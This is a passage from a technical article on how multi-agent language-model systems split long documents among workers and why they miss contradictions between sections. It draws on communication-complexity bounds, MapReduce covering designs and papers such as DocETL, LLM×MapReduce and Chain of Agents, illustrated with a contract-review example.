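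Chu and Shen also built a task in which they could vary the reporting loss. Each of two agents had a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a two-bit code. Knowing whether the two bits were equal gave a further clue about the machine, but one bit alone gave none. Over nine settings, the theoretical reporting loss ranged from 0 to 0.693 nats. For the larger Qwen model, the measured loss from using probabilities instead of facts was always within 0.020 nats of the theoretical value. The smaller model's results were further from the theoretical values because it made mistakes both in estimating probabilities and in reading the complete evidence.

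The third task was a lookup, and unlike in the first two, it was unclear which facts needed sending. One agent had an error code, and the other had a manual listing whether each of 16 or 64 codes required service. With messages limited to 64 tokens, a program that sent entries from the manual in order had room for only seven. The final reader gave the right answer in 74 of 100 cases, but the requested entry had reached it in only 29, so at least 45 of the right answers were guesses. Both Qwen models were right in all 100 cases when the agent with the manual knew the code from the start or received it from the other agent before replying.

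In principle, asking first can greatly reduce the number of bits sent. An agent that has to prepare for any question about a manual of K entries must send a number of bits proportional to K. If it gets the code first, the question takes log₂ K bits (rounded up) and the answer takes one, for a total of 11 bits when there are 1,024 entries. But asking first isn't always necessary. When Chu and Shen wrote the smaller manuals in a compact code, the whole manual fitted within 64 tokens, and the reader answered all 50 sampled cases correctly without an initial question.

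Delivering all the facts wasn't always enough either. The complete table for a 1,024-entry manual fitted within a 256-token message, but the larger Qwen model read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Asking first also gave 25 out of 25, but used about eight times as much computation as reading the table with the smaller limit.

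Agents also left things out when they chose the facts themselves. When they took turns in the specifications task, the two Qwen models got 50 and 53 of the 60 cases right, and in every error the final reader was missing a relevant fact. The first speaker was allowed 21 tokens and its three relevant facts would have fitted in 19, but it was advised to send at most two facts. When each agent chose independently and had 32 tokens, both models got all 60 right. In the lookup task, Gemma failed to pass on the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, so asking first gave it no advantage.

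The tests used small models on synthetic tasks. In most of them, the agents only chose numbered facts and a program copied those facts exactly, whereas a worker reviewing a contract has to decide what counts as a fact and how to phrase it. A stronger model would probably choose and read facts better, so the failures in those steps may not occur in current systems. The reporting loss would be the same for any model, because it occurs even when the reports are perfect.

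### Three levels of communication

If verdicts are not enough, the workers need to send more. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) examines how much, using an idealised version of the language models behind most current agents. In its setup, w agents each receive an equal share of an input of length N and can send each other single tokens. One of them, the manager, gives the final answer. The paper finds three patterns.

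| Task | Example | Messages needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find the notice period | A fixed number | Fixed |
| State tracking | Is the number of 1s in a string even? | Proportional to w | About N/w + log w |
| k-hop reasoning | Who is the boss of George's friend? | Proportional to k | Proportional to k |

Recall is the easiest task. Every worker gets the question, and the worker that finds the answer sends it to the manager. A larger document needs more workers, but not more messages or time.

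**State tracking** means applying a series of changes in order, such as the moves in a chess game. The simplest case is checking whether a string contains an even number of 1s. If four workers each get two digits of the string 11100100, they find an even, odd, odd and even number of 1s. Combining neighbouring results gives odd for each half, so the total is even. Every worker has to send its result, because any part could change the answer, but the work finishes sooner than with a single agent.

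In **k-hop reasoning**, k is the number of links in a chain of facts, such as the one from "Restricted Party" to Schedule B. Adding workers lets the system handle more text, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to follow the chain in the worst case, where different workers hold successive links.

Splitting a task never reduces the total computation by more than a constant factor, since one agent could take the turns of all the others. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that splitting can't save time without more communication. If a fixed number of messages is enough for any number of agents, a single agent can solve the task in a fixed number of steps.

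The paper's experiments with two Llama 3 models mostly agree with the theory. As documents got longer, a group of workers kept finding a planted fact, while agents that each read the whole text and then voted got worse at it. For k-hop questions, passing the answer from one worker to the next generally beat voting, and the advantage grew with the number of hops. But errors can accumulate as workers merge results. In the even-or-odd task, if each merging step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the paper's formula gives about a 36% chance of a wrong answer after merging 64 digits two at a time.

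The paper also warns that a single manager can become the new bottleneck when many workers report to it, and suggests merging the results in stages. Merging in stages can hide contradictions, because a manager's summary of sections 1–4 may leave out a fact that conflicts with something in sections 5–8.

In all three tasks, the workers know what to look for. The same can be true of a contract review if the orchestrator supplies the questions. If it asks every worker which court or tribunal hears disputes about termination, one returns "arbitration in Singapore" and another "the Tokyo District Court", and the composer can compare the two answers. Finding this contradiction is then little harder than recall. But a list of questions covers only the contradictions that someone anticipated. When the request is to find any contradiction, the workers may have to send much more.

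### The cost of looking for any contradiction

Communication complexity is the study of how much separate parties must tell each other to compute something together. In one of its standard problems, *set disjointness*, Alice and Bob each have a set of items from the same catalogue of n items and must determine whether their sets share an item. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known results. To always get the right answer, Alice and Bob must exchange a number of bits proportional to n. In 1992, Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and separately Razborov, proved that this remains true even if the parties may use random choices and make occasional errors.

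Any instance of this problem can be turned into a contract:

1. Section 1 lists the items in Alice's set and permits the supplier to ship them.
2. Section 2 lists the items in Bob's set and forbids the supplier to ship them.
3. One worker reads section 1 and another reads section 2.
4. The contract contradicts itself exactly when some item is on both lists.

A system that could always find the contradiction with short messages would therefore also solve set disjointness with short messages, which is impossible.

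The simplest case, in which the worker on section 1 sends one return and receives no questions, has an elementary proof. A catalogue of n items allows 2ⁿ different lists, but there are fewer than 2ⁿ returns shorter than n bits. So if all the worker's returns are that short, at least two different lists must produce the same one. Some item is on one of these lists but not on the other. If section 2 forbids only that item, the contract that lists it contradicts itself and the other doesn't. But both contracts produce the same returns from sections 1 and 2, so the composer can't tell them apart.

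Back-and-forth questions don't avoid this bound. They helped in the lookup task because one agent knew which entry it needed, but here any of the n items could be the one on both lists. Adding workers or a shared message board doesn't avoid it either. *Space Complexity Dichotomies for Subgraph Finding Problems in the Streaming Model* (2026) cites a version in which a fixed number of parties each have a set and write messages on a board they can all read. Finding out whether some item is in every set still takes a number of bits proportional to the catalogue's size.

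This is a worst-case bound. It says that short messages must fail for some pairs of lists, not that they fail for ordinary contracts. There are several ways in which real lists can be easier:

- **Short lists.** Hunter and colleagues cite a method by Håstad and Wigderson whose cost is proportional to the length of the lists, however large the catalogue is. It allows a small chance of error.
- **Independent lists.** If the contents of one list reveal nothing about the other, a number of bits proportional to √n is enough, again with some chance of error. Contracts may not qualify, because the same drafter usually writes both lists.
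- **Complete lists.** If every item is on at least one list, the workers only need to return the lengths of their lists. The lengths add up to more than n exactly when some item is on both. For 10,000 items, each length takes just 14 bits.

Even the worst case can fit easily within a composer's context window. Chu and Shen's compact code put 1,024 yes-or-no entries into about 240 tokens. At that rate, a list from a catalogue of 10,000 items would take roughly 2,300 tokens, which is still several times the length of a half-page summary. The bound is therefore most relevant to systems that keep their summaries at a fixed length while the documents grow.

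## Giving workers overlapping parts

The argument above fails for any two sections that the same worker reads. A designer can increase the number of such pairs by letting the parts overlap, so that a section goes to several workers. Each extra copy adds another reading, and some arrangements cover far more pairs than others for the same amount of reading.

### Surrounding context

The kind of overlap that takes the least computation gives each worker a little of the text around its own part. *DocETL*, an open-source system that Shankar, Chambers and colleagues (2024) built for running language models over large collections of documents, does this in two steps. A "split" step cuts a document into chunks, and a "gather" step adds context to each chunk, such as neighbouring chunks, the headings above it or summaries of earlier chunks. Tags show the model which text is the chunk and which is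 context.

Suppose a system also gives each of the five workers on the contract the section just before its own part. The number of section pairs that some worker reads together rises from 3 to 9, and the workers read 12 sections in total, counting repeats, instead of 8. Every two neighbouring sections now have a worker who reads both, but still no worker reads both the arbitration clause in section 2 and the Tokyo clause in section 7.

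Giving every worker section 1, instead of the section just before its own, also covers 9 pairs with 12 readings, but they are mostly different pairs. If section 1 defines "Business Day" by the wrong calendar, every worker whose section contains a deadline also has the definition, so all three resulting defects become visible, whereas none would be visible with the preceding section. DocETL allows both arrangements, and one of its examples combines the first chunk in full with summaries of the chunks in between.

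Wider windows quickly increase the amount of reading. In one example from the paper, DocETL's optimiser, which generates and compares alternative plans, tries up to five chunks before and two after each chunk. If 40 workers each had one section of a 40-section document plus that much context, they would read each section about 7.6 times on average. They would still cover only 252 of the 780 pairs of sections, or 32%, because most of the extra reading repeats pairs of nearby sections that other workers already cover.

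A worker that sees only the headings can tell that a clause belongs under "Termination", for example, but not what other sections provide. Summaries supply some of that content. If the worker on section 7 receives a summary of section 2 that mentions arbitration in Singapore, it can find the conflict with its own section. Giving each worker summaries of all earlier sections creates one such chance for every pair, since one of the two sections always comes later. However, a summary may omit the fact that matters, for the same reasons that a worker's return may.

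Shankar and colleagues tested DocETL on 227 California police files, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the time. The optimiser chose a plan that split files into chunks of 12,840 tokens and accompanied each with two previous chunks in full, summaries of earlier ones and the relevant headings. A language model judged that 80% of the resulting summaries described each instance of misconduct extensively, compared with 76% for a similar plan without chunks. The chunked plan cost $1.35 and the other $0.55. These results are weak evidence about the value of surrounding context, because the average file, at 12,500 tokens, was shorter than one chunk.

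In a test on 50 legal contracts, the optimiser kept the text whole and divided the question among 21 model calls, each of which read the full contract and looked for one to three types of clause. Average recall, the share of relevant clauses that the system found, rose from 43% to 72%, while the cost rose from $0.08 to $1.46. Each call reads all the sections together, but one that looks only for dates is unlikely to report that two sections name different courts.

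### Covering every pair

A system can cover all 28 pairs of sections in the eight-section contract by dividing the sections into four groups of two and giving each of six workers a different pair of groups.

| Worker | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sections 1–2 | Sections 3–4 |
| 2 | Sections 1–2 | Sections 5–6 |
| 3 | Sections 1–2 | Sections 7–8 |
| 4 | Sections 3–4 | Sections 5–6 |
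| 5 | Sections 3–4 | Sections 7–8 |
| 6 | Sections 5–6 | Sections 7–8 |

For any two sections from different groups, exactly one worker reads both. If the two sections are from the same group, three workers read both. Worker 3 has both forum clauses. Each worker reads half the contract and three workers read each section, so the total reading is three times the length of the contract.

Computer scientists have studied such arrangements for MapReduce, a system for processing large datasets on many machines. A "reducer" in MapReduce processes the data the system brings together for it, and its limited capacity is comparable to a worker's context window. *Assignment Problems of Different-Sized Inputs in MapReduce* (Afrati, Dolev and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the same scheme with seven inputs, divided into four groups and assigned to six reducers.

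*Designing Good MapReduce Algorithms* (Ullman, 2012) describes a Stanford student project that used overlapping parts on a larger scale. To find harmful drug combinations, the students had to compare the records of 6,500 drugs in pairs. They first planned one reducer per pair, which meant sending 6,499 copies of each record, at about a megabyte per copy, and the job failed. They then formed 65 groups of 100 drugs and gave each reducer two groups, so each record needed only 64 copies. Ullman says this reduced the traffic from about 20 terabytes to about 200 gigabytes. Multiplying the number of copies by the record size gives about twice as much in both cases, but the same hundredfold saving.

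With g equal groups, there are g(g − 1)/2 workers, and each reads 2/g of the document. Each section has g − 1 readers, because its group is paired with each of the others. The smallest useful number of groups is three, which gives three workers that each read two thirds of the document. Two workers can't cover every pair of sections unless one reads everything.

### The minimum amount of reading

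Suppose a worker can hold q of the n sections. Each section has to meet n − 1 others, and every worker that reads it can bring it together with at most q − 1 of them. Each section therefore needs at least

(n − 1)/(q − 1)

readings, rounded up to a whole number. For eight sections and workers that hold four, this is 7/3, which rounds up to 3. The scheme with six workers is therefore the best possible. It needs 24 section readings in total, and fewer than six workers could not provide them.

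Afrati, Das Sarma and colleagues (2012), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Cost of a Map-Reduce Computation*, give a general recipe that leads to the same bound. It starts from the outputs that the system has to produce, which here are the comparisons between sections:

1. A worker with qᵢ sections covers qᵢ(qᵢ − 1)/2 pairs.
2. Together, the workers must cover all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so Σ qᵢ(qᵢ − 1) ≥ n(n − 1).
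3. No worker has more than q sections, so replacing qᵢ − 1 with q − 1 can only increase the left side. This gives (q − 1) Σ qᵢ ≥ n(n − 1).
4. Dividing by n(q − 1) gives Σ qᵢ/n ≥ (n − 1)/(q − 1). The left side is the average number of readings per section, which Afrati and colleagues call the replication rate.

For a document of 40 sections, pairing groups needs more readings than the minimum in every case but one:

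| Groups | Workers | Sections per worker | Readings per section | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 190 | 4 | 19 | 13 |

If each worker reads eight sections, nine readings of each section can cover every pair. The window of neighbouring sections also gave each worker up to eight sections, but it covered less than a third of the pairs with an average of 7.6 readings per section.

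Mathematicians call a set of equal-sized groups that brings every pair together at least once a *covering design*. Some designs reach the lower bound. *Matching bounds for the all-pairs MapReduce problem* (Afrati and Ullman, 2013) gives one for q² sections when q is prime. For example, nine sections can be arranged in a three-by-three square. Three workers each read a row, three each read a column, and six each read a diagonal, which continues on the opposite side when it reaches an edge. These twelve workers cover all 36 pairs and read each section four times, which is the minimum when a worker can hold only three sections.

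Real sections differ in length. If the whole document has s tokens and each worker can hold q tokens, the 2015 paper by Afrati and colleagues shows that the workers must read at least s²/q tokens in total for every pair of sections to be read together. For a document of 3 million tokens and workers with windows of 1 million, that is at least 9 million tokens. If the sections fit neatly into six groups of 500,000 tokens, pairing the groups takes 15 workers and 15 million tokens. Finding the best arrangement for unequal sections is NP-hard, which means no known method is always fast, but simple methods for packing sections into groups give a usable arrangement. If two sections together are longer than a worker's window, no worker can hold both in full.

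When one agent can hold the whole document, covering every pair by overlap always takes more reading than giving that agent the text once. Afrati and colleagues make the same point about MapReduce in a 2012 paper, where a single machine is the most efficient choice if the data fits on it. Overlap is therefore mainly useful when a document is too long for one context window, or when a model reads half a document much more reliably than the whole.

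A worker with both clauses may still fail to compare them, or may wrongly report a conflict because the clause that reconciles them is outside its part. The composer would also have to merge up to three reports of the same local defect. But if one worker misses a fault in section 1, two others could still catch it.

### Conflicts among three sections

The six workers can still miss a conflict that is visible only when three sections are read together. Each worker has four sections, which contain four sets of three, so together the workers cover 24 of the 56 possible sets. The other 32 sets each include sections from three different groups, and no worker has more than two groups.

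The delivery conflict among sections 2, 5 and 7 is one of these. Worker 2 has the deadline and the approval requirement, but not the fact that the customer has 90 days to approve. It could return an open question about how long approval may take, but it can't establish the conflict by itself.

Applying the same recipe to groups of three gives a minimum of

(n − 1)(n − 2) / ((q − 1)(q − 2))

readings per section. For eight sections and workers that hold four, this is 42/6 = 7, which means at least 14 workers. An arrangement with exactly 14 exists. Number the sections from 0 to 7 in binary and give a worker every set of four in which each binary digit is 1 an even number of times. Any three sections then determine the fourth, so exactly one worker reads them together. This takes more than twice as much reading as covering the pairs.

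### Choosing which parts to read together

Most pairs of sections in a contract have little to do with each other, so a system can reduce the amount of reading by putting together only the pairs that seem related. A simple program can find some of these without a language model. If section 3 contains the phrase "subject to section 11", the two should go to the same worker. If section 1 defines a term, it should go with every section that uses it. But this method would miss the two forum clauses if neither refers to the other and they share no defined term.

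A broader choice is to compare one set of sections with another. A system might, for example, check a main agreement against its schedules but not the schedules against one another, so it would miss contradictions between two schedules. Afrati and colleagues' 2015 paper also gives a lower bound on the tokens workers must read in this case, 2xy/q, where x and y are the lengths of the two sets and q is the size of each worker's window. With windows of 1 million tokens, checking an agreement of 1 million tokens against schedules of 2 million would require reading at least 4 million tokens, compared with 9 million for checking every pair of sections.

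DocETL can also select pairs by similarity, which Shankar and colleagues call blocking. It uses this mainly to find different names for the same person or thing. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a language model compares two texts only if their lists are similar enough. DocETL sets the threshold by testing a sample of pairs and choosing the value that keeps 95% of the true matches in the sample. But the sample contains only pairs that already scored high on the same similarity measure, so the threshold could keep a much lower share of all true matches.

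In one test, DocETL had to match 250 medical papers with a list of 24,300 drug reactions, or about 6 million pairs. It selected which pairs to check, which reduced the work to roughly 12,000 language model calls. Besides similarity, it used a rule that every word in a reaction's name must appear in the paper. DocETL scored 0.371 on a measure that here roughly reflects the share of known reactions found, while a pipeline that selected by similarity alone scored 0.206. Shankar and colleagues think the word rule may have found matches with low similarity scores, which suggests that a system for contracts should also use several signals.

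Since DocETL's first release, its developers have added a shortcut that skips comparisons when earlier ones already imply the answer. If records A and B name the same officer, and so do B and C, DocETL doesn't need to compare A with C. This shortcut doesn't work for finding contradictions, because section 2 may be compatible with section 5, and section 5 with section 7, while sections 2 and 7 contradict each other.

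### Tree of Agents

The workers can also choose for themselves what else to read, based on what the others found in a first round. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Tree of Agents*, built such a system for answering questions about long texts:

1. The system splits the text into chunks, usually five, and gives each agent one chunk and the question. Each agent returns an answer and the evidence for it.
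2. Each agent reads the others' answers and evidence, then chooses which of their chunks it wants to see.
3. The agent reads the chosen chunks one at a time, in every possible order. After each chunk, it updates its facts and its answer. If it judges a chunk useless, it abandons that order.
4. Each agent gives a final answer based on the longest sequence of chunks it completed. The majority answer wins, and agents that found too little information don't count.

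The different orders form the tree. An agent that chooses three chunks can read them in six orders, and completing all six would take 18 further readings. Orders that begin the same way can share their first steps, which reduces the total to 15.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 200 multiple-choice questions about novels, 100 from each of two collections. They compared it with agents that each read one chunk and then voted, and with Chain of Agents, in which each worker passes its findings to the next.

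| Model | Questions | Separate readers, then a vote | Chain of Agents | Tree of Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DetectiveQA | 33.0% | 25.3% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NovelQA | 34.3% | 26.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DetectiveQA | 46.7% | 31.0% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | NovelQA | 41.3% | 48.0% | 47.3% |

Tree of Agents beat separate reading by 6 to 21 percentage points. Its advantage over Chain of Agents is less certain, because the chain used small chunks of about 4,000 tokens. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, the chain's scores with Llama rose to 45% and 41%. Tree of Agents also used about 25% more tokens than the chain on NovelQA and 127% more on DetectiveQA with DeepSeek-V3. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 are now old models, and the tests didn't involve contradictions.

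In the one case that Yu and colleagues describe in detail, the agents must work out how three victims are related. One agent reads four of the five chunks, and the others each ask for one more. Together, the agents cover seven of the ten pairs of chunks, but no agent reads chunk 1 with chunk 0, 2 or 3. They all reach the same answer, so the gaps may not have mattered for this question. If the task had been to find contradictions, the agents would have missed any between chunks 1 and 2.

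Even with the seven pairs, an agent never has the text of both chunks at once. When it opens a new chunk, it keeps only the facts it took from earlier ones. An agent looking for any contradiction might therefore read section 2 without noting the arbitration clause, then find nothing wrong with the Tokyo clause in section 7.

If the selection overlooks a pair, the argument from the previous section applies to that pair again. Selecting from first-round findings is especially likely to miss pairs, since a worker that receives only "sound" from every other worker has no reason to ask for another section. The facts that would show a contradiction are often the same ones that would make a worker suspect it. Majority voting can also lose a contradiction that one worker found, if the workers that never read both clauses answer that there is none. A review system should therefore keep and check each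 worker's findings instead of voting on them.

### The coverage statement

A user can't tell from an ordinary combined report whether the system compared two sections and found no conflict, or never compared them. A *coverage statement* in the report lists the pairs of sections that some agent read together and the pairs that no agent did. For the original five-way split, it could be brief: "Agents read sections 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 7 and 8 together. No agent read any other pair together." A user worried about the forum clauses would then know to ask for an agent to read sections 2 and 7 together.

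A program can produce this list without a language model. It records which sections were in each agent's context, marks every pair within each context, and lists the unmarked pairs. For a document of 40 sections, a grid is easier to read than a list of 780 pairs. The statement should also separate pairs where an agent had both sections in full from pairs where it had only a summary of one. Otherwise, a system that passes summaries forward could appear to have covered every pair.

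A log of who did what doesn't show which pairs of sections no worker compared. It might record that worker 1 reviewed sections 1–2, worker 5 reviewed sections 7–8, and both finished without errors. The review looks complete because all eight sections appear in the log, even though no worker compared sections 2 and 7. The log records only what workers did, so to find a missing comparison, someone has to list every pair and check each one against the log.

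Even that works only if the program logs the exact text in each agent's context at each step, including any text that the software has shortened or removed. An entry such as "reviewed the liability clauses" doesn't show which sections the worker read. A record that a worker opened section 2 doesn't show whether the software had already condensed that section by the time the worker reached section 7.

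Even if a coverage statement lists every pair of sections, it doesn't show whether any worker could have found a conflict among three. With the six workers, it would list all 28 pairs as read together, although no worker could see all three sections involved in the delivery conflict. It also doesn't show whether a worker compared the two sections in a pair, so a user should read it as a list of pairs in which the system could have found a conflict.

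## Sending extracted facts instead of verdicts

If the workers return what the clauses say as well as their verdicts, the composer can find a contradiction between two sections that no worker read together. Each worker reads only its own part, and the composer has the facts from all the parts in its context window. It can also find conflicts among three sections without any extra reading. In the delivery example, the three clauses the composer needs can come from three different workers.

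Two designs from 2024 still serve as reference points for newer systems. In LLM×MapReduce, the workers read in parallel and fill in records with fixed fields. In Chain of Agents, the workers read one after another, and each passes a note to the next. Both designs were made for answering questions, so they need some adapting to look for contradictions.

### What a record has to contain

To check whether two dispute clauses conflict, the composer needs the forum each clause names, the disputes it covers, whether the forum is compulsory, and any exceptions. If it receives only "arbitration in Singapore" from one worker and "the Tokyo District Court" from another, it can't determine whether the clauses conflict, because the contract may send different disputes to different places.

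| Field | Worker on sections 1–2 | Worker on sections 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Section | 2 | 7 |
| Subject | Where disputes go | Where disputes go |
| Disputes covered | All | Those about termination |
| Forum | Arbitration at SIAC | Tokyo District Court |
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes, exclusive |
| Exceptions | None | None |

From these two records, the composer can work out that the clauses conflict over termination. If a worker leaves out which disputes a clause covers, the composer can only suspect a conflict. If section 2 began with "except as provided in section 7" and the worker left that out, the composer would report a contradiction that doesn't exist.

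*ContraVis* (2026), a tool for reviewing contracts, allows for this last possibility. It shows each suspected contradiction with the passages behind it, and the user can mark it as true, false or a contextual exception. A record should therefore also quote the clause, so that the composer doesn't depend entirely on the worker's paraphrase.

The workers in Fukui's experiment had no reason to return records like these, because Fukui did not tell them that the document had been split or that other workers existed. Each returned a review of its own sections, so the low detection rates in that experiment apply to composers that merge reviews. Detection rates might be higher if workers returned facts instead.

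### LLM×MapReduce

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM×MapReduce*, adapted the MapReduce approach to texts that are too long for a model's context window. The system takes a question Q and a text in chunks x₁ to xₙ, and works in three stages:

1. **Map.** A worker reads each chunk together with the question and returns a record, sᵢ = map(xᵢ, Q).
2. **Collapse.** If the records are too long for one context window, the system divides them into groups that fit, and a model compresses each group into one record with the same fields. The system repeats this until everything fits. If the records fit from the start, it skips this stage.
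3. **Reduce.** A model reads the remaining records and the question, then writes the answer.

Each record has four fields: the relevant facts, the reasoning from those facts to an answer, the answer itself, and a confidence score out of 5. A worker that finds nothing relevant returns "NO INFORMATION", which the later stages ignore.

Separate workers might use the confidence scale differently, so the prompt gives them all the same scored examples. In one example, the text says that Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim that he can swim gets 5 points, that he will become an athlete gets 3.5, and that he can play chess gets 0.

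Suppose the user asks this system where a dispute about termination must be heard. The worker on sections 1–2 finds the arbitration clause and infers that it covers termination, so it might return "Singapore" with a confidence of 4. The worker on sections 7–8 finds a clause about termination itself and returns "Tokyo" with a confidence of 5. The reduce model now has both facts, but it is meant to resolve conflicts between chunks using the confidence scores, so it may answer only "Tokyo". Zhou and colleagues treat such a conflict as an obstacle to the right answer. In a contract review, the user wants to know about the conflict, so the prompt would have to tell the model to report conflicts instead of settling them.

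If the user asks whether any clauses contradict each other, the contradiction can disappear even earlier. Neither worker's part contains a contradiction, so both may return "NO INFORMATION". In a very long document, the collapse stage can also lose it, for example if a model shortens "all disputes go to arbitration in Singapore" to "arbitration in Singapore" before any model sees the two records together.

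Zhou and colleagues tested LLM×MapReduce on nine tasks from InfiniteBench, a benchmark whose inputs average over 100,000 tokens. The workers ran on Llama 3 70B, which could take in only 8,000 tokens at once. The system averaged 68.7 points, compared with 57.3 for GPT-4 without splitting. LongAgent, an earlier system in which a leader groups the workers' answers and picks a representative of each group at random, averaged 53.8. On 20 examples of 128,000 tokens each, LLM×MapReduce was also faster than a version of Llama extended to take in the whole text.

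They then removed parts of the design to find out what each contributed:

| Version | Retrieval | English-language tasks | Debugging code | Finding numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.6 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| Without the shared confidence examples | 96.0 | 39.2 | 58.1 | 90.0 |
| Also without the four-field record | 97.1 | 25.9 | 46.5 | 56.0 |

The record mattered much more than the confidence examples. Removing it lowered scores by another 13 points on the English-language tasks and 34 points on finding numbers, such as the second smallest in a long list. Removing it had little effect on retrieval, where a worker that finds the fact can return it in almost any format. In all these tasks, the workers had the user's request before they started to read.

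### Chain of Agents

Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Chain of Agents*, a paper at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, had the workers read in sequence:

1. The system splits the text into chunks c₁ to cₗ and starts with an empty note.
2. Worker i reads its chunk, the question q and the previous worker's note, then writes a new note that covers both: noteᵢ = worker(noteᵢ₋₁, cᵢ, q).
3. A manager receives the last note and the question, but none of the original text, and writes the answer.

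Zhang and Sun (2025) illustrate this in *Chain of Agents*, a shorter account on Google's research site, with the question "Who is the grandchild of A?" The first chunk gives A's spouse as D, the second gives A's child as B, the third has nothing relevant, and the fourth gives B's child as C. The third worker passes on the fact about B, so the fourth can conclude that A's grandchild is C. The note it receives no longer mentions D. That omission is harmless for this question, but in an open review a later passage might state that A never married, and no worker could notice the contradiction.

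In the contract example, the worker on sections 1–2 has to put the arbitration clause in its note, and the next three workers have to keep it there. The fifth worker then has the note and the full text of section 7. If it notices the conflict, it has to record the conflict in the last note, and the manager has to include it in the report. In one respect this is easier than filling in parallel records, because the fifth worker reads the later clause in the original and only the earlier clause has to be passed along as an extract.

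But a longer chain is more likely to lose the earlier clause. If each worker that rewrites the note has an independent 95% chance of keeping the clause, the chance that it remains after three rewrites is 86%. In a chain of 20 workers, a clause from the first part goes through 18 rewrites before it reaches the last worker, and the chance falls to 40%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the chain on nine datasets with six models. For text-bison, a Google model that could take in 8,000 tokens, the scores on four sets of questions were:

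| Design | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, with the text cut off at the limit | 45.6 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 61.9 |
| One agent with the passages most similar to the question | 51.9 | 33.8 | 14.2 | 55.3 |
| Separate workers, then a vote | 43.0 | 26.7 | 11.3 | 59.3 |
| Separate workers that send notes to a manager | 50.6 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 64.2 |
| Chain of Agents | 53.6 | 37.1 | 25.3 | 65.4 |

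The last three rows compare verdicts, parallel notes and chained notes. Notes beat verdicts on all four datasets, and chained notes beat parallel notes by about 8 points on MuSiQue and NarrativeQA. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several passages. Chained notes give each worker the earlier facts, so it doesn't have to guess which new ones matter.

The manager also improved performance: when the last worker answered directly instead, the MuSiQue score fell from 37.1 to 26.8. Giving the manager all the notes instead of only the last one also lowered performance, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to conflicts between notes. This is a bad sign for finding contradictions, since the last note may be easier to use partly because the workers have already smoothed over their disagreements.

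The comparison between chains and parallel records isn't settled. When Zhou and colleagues ran Chain of Agents with Llama 3 on InfiniteBench, it averaged only 16.0 points and found a simple passkey hidden in the text 9% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' own test of finding planted facts, the chain scored 97.8%. A difference this large suggests that something in the prompts or the model made the chain fail in Zhou and colleagues' run.

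One possible cause is what Zhang and colleagues call "catastrophic collapse". If a worker writes "not mentioned" in its note, the next worker tends to repeat it, and the chain may end with "not mentioned" even if a later chunk contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing such phrases from the notes, telling workers to ignore irrelevant content, or running the chain again. In a contract review, "no problems so far" could have the same effect.

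### How chains lose facts

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much was lost along the chain. They scored every note against the correct answer, then subtracted the final answer's score from the best note's score. If the final answer was better, they counted the loss as zero. The average loss was between 0.9 and 3.9 points, depending on the dataset, and they call this negligible. However, this measure misses any fact that no worker wrote down. If the first worker omits the arbitration clause, no note contains the contradiction and the measured loss is zero.

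The reading order also affects what information is kept. Reading from the last chunk to the first lowered the MuSiQue score from 37.1 to 29.8. A random order scored 34.6, although on HotpotQA it slightly beat the normal order. Zhang and colleagues also ran the chain in five random orders and counted the best answer for each question, which raised the MuSiQue score to 60.2. Five runs in the normal order reached 55.7 by the same method, so most of the gain came from having five attempts.

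In *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the loss by reading related chunks close together. Their program measures the similarity of every pair of chunks, links the chunks into a tree that keeps the strongest connections, and reads outwards from the chunk most similar to the question. Compared with reading in document order, this raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about books from 65.2% to 70.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 82.8% to 85.1% for GPT-4.1.

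These gains are uncertain. A second comparison used a different similarity measure, which shouldn't affect the baseline score, since the baseline keeps the document in its own order. But GPT-4.1-mini's baseline score was 73.3%, which differed by 8 points from the first comparison, perhaps because the runs used different questions. That difference is larger than the gain from reordering. For the contract, the method might bring the two forum clauses closer together, since both are about disputes. It would help less with a definition and a deadline that share few words.

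Later systems train a model to write better notes, but position and order still matter. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PARSER*, tested two such systems, MemAgent and ReMemR1, on questions that require several facts. They varied one thing at a time:

- **Position.** In documents of 894,000 tokens, MemAgent did markedly worse when the facts were between 50% and 70% of the way through. Li and colleagues suggest that facts in the middle arrive when the memory is already full, and later updates can then overwrite them. ReMemR1, which can look up its earlier notes, was less affected.
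- **Order.** Both systems did much worse when a fact came before the one that made it relevant. For example, a director's date of death seems irrelevant until the reader learns which film the director made.
- **Distance.** Both got worse as the gap between two facts grew, even when the facts were in the helpful order.

The order problem is especially serious for contradictions. When the first worker reads the arbitration clause, nothing in sections 1–2 suggests that it will matter. If the order is reversed, the first worker has the same problem with the Tokyo clause.

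Li and colleagues' own system, PARSER, avoids a chain. A lead agent that never sees the document sends a question to one worker per chunk, collects their findings, and uses them to write the next question. Because the workers can reread their chunks, they don't have to predict later questions. With 4-billion-parameter models on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset that none of the three systems had trained on, accuracy changed as follows when the documents grew from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens:

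| System | 7,000 tokens | 896,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 67.5% | 45.1% |
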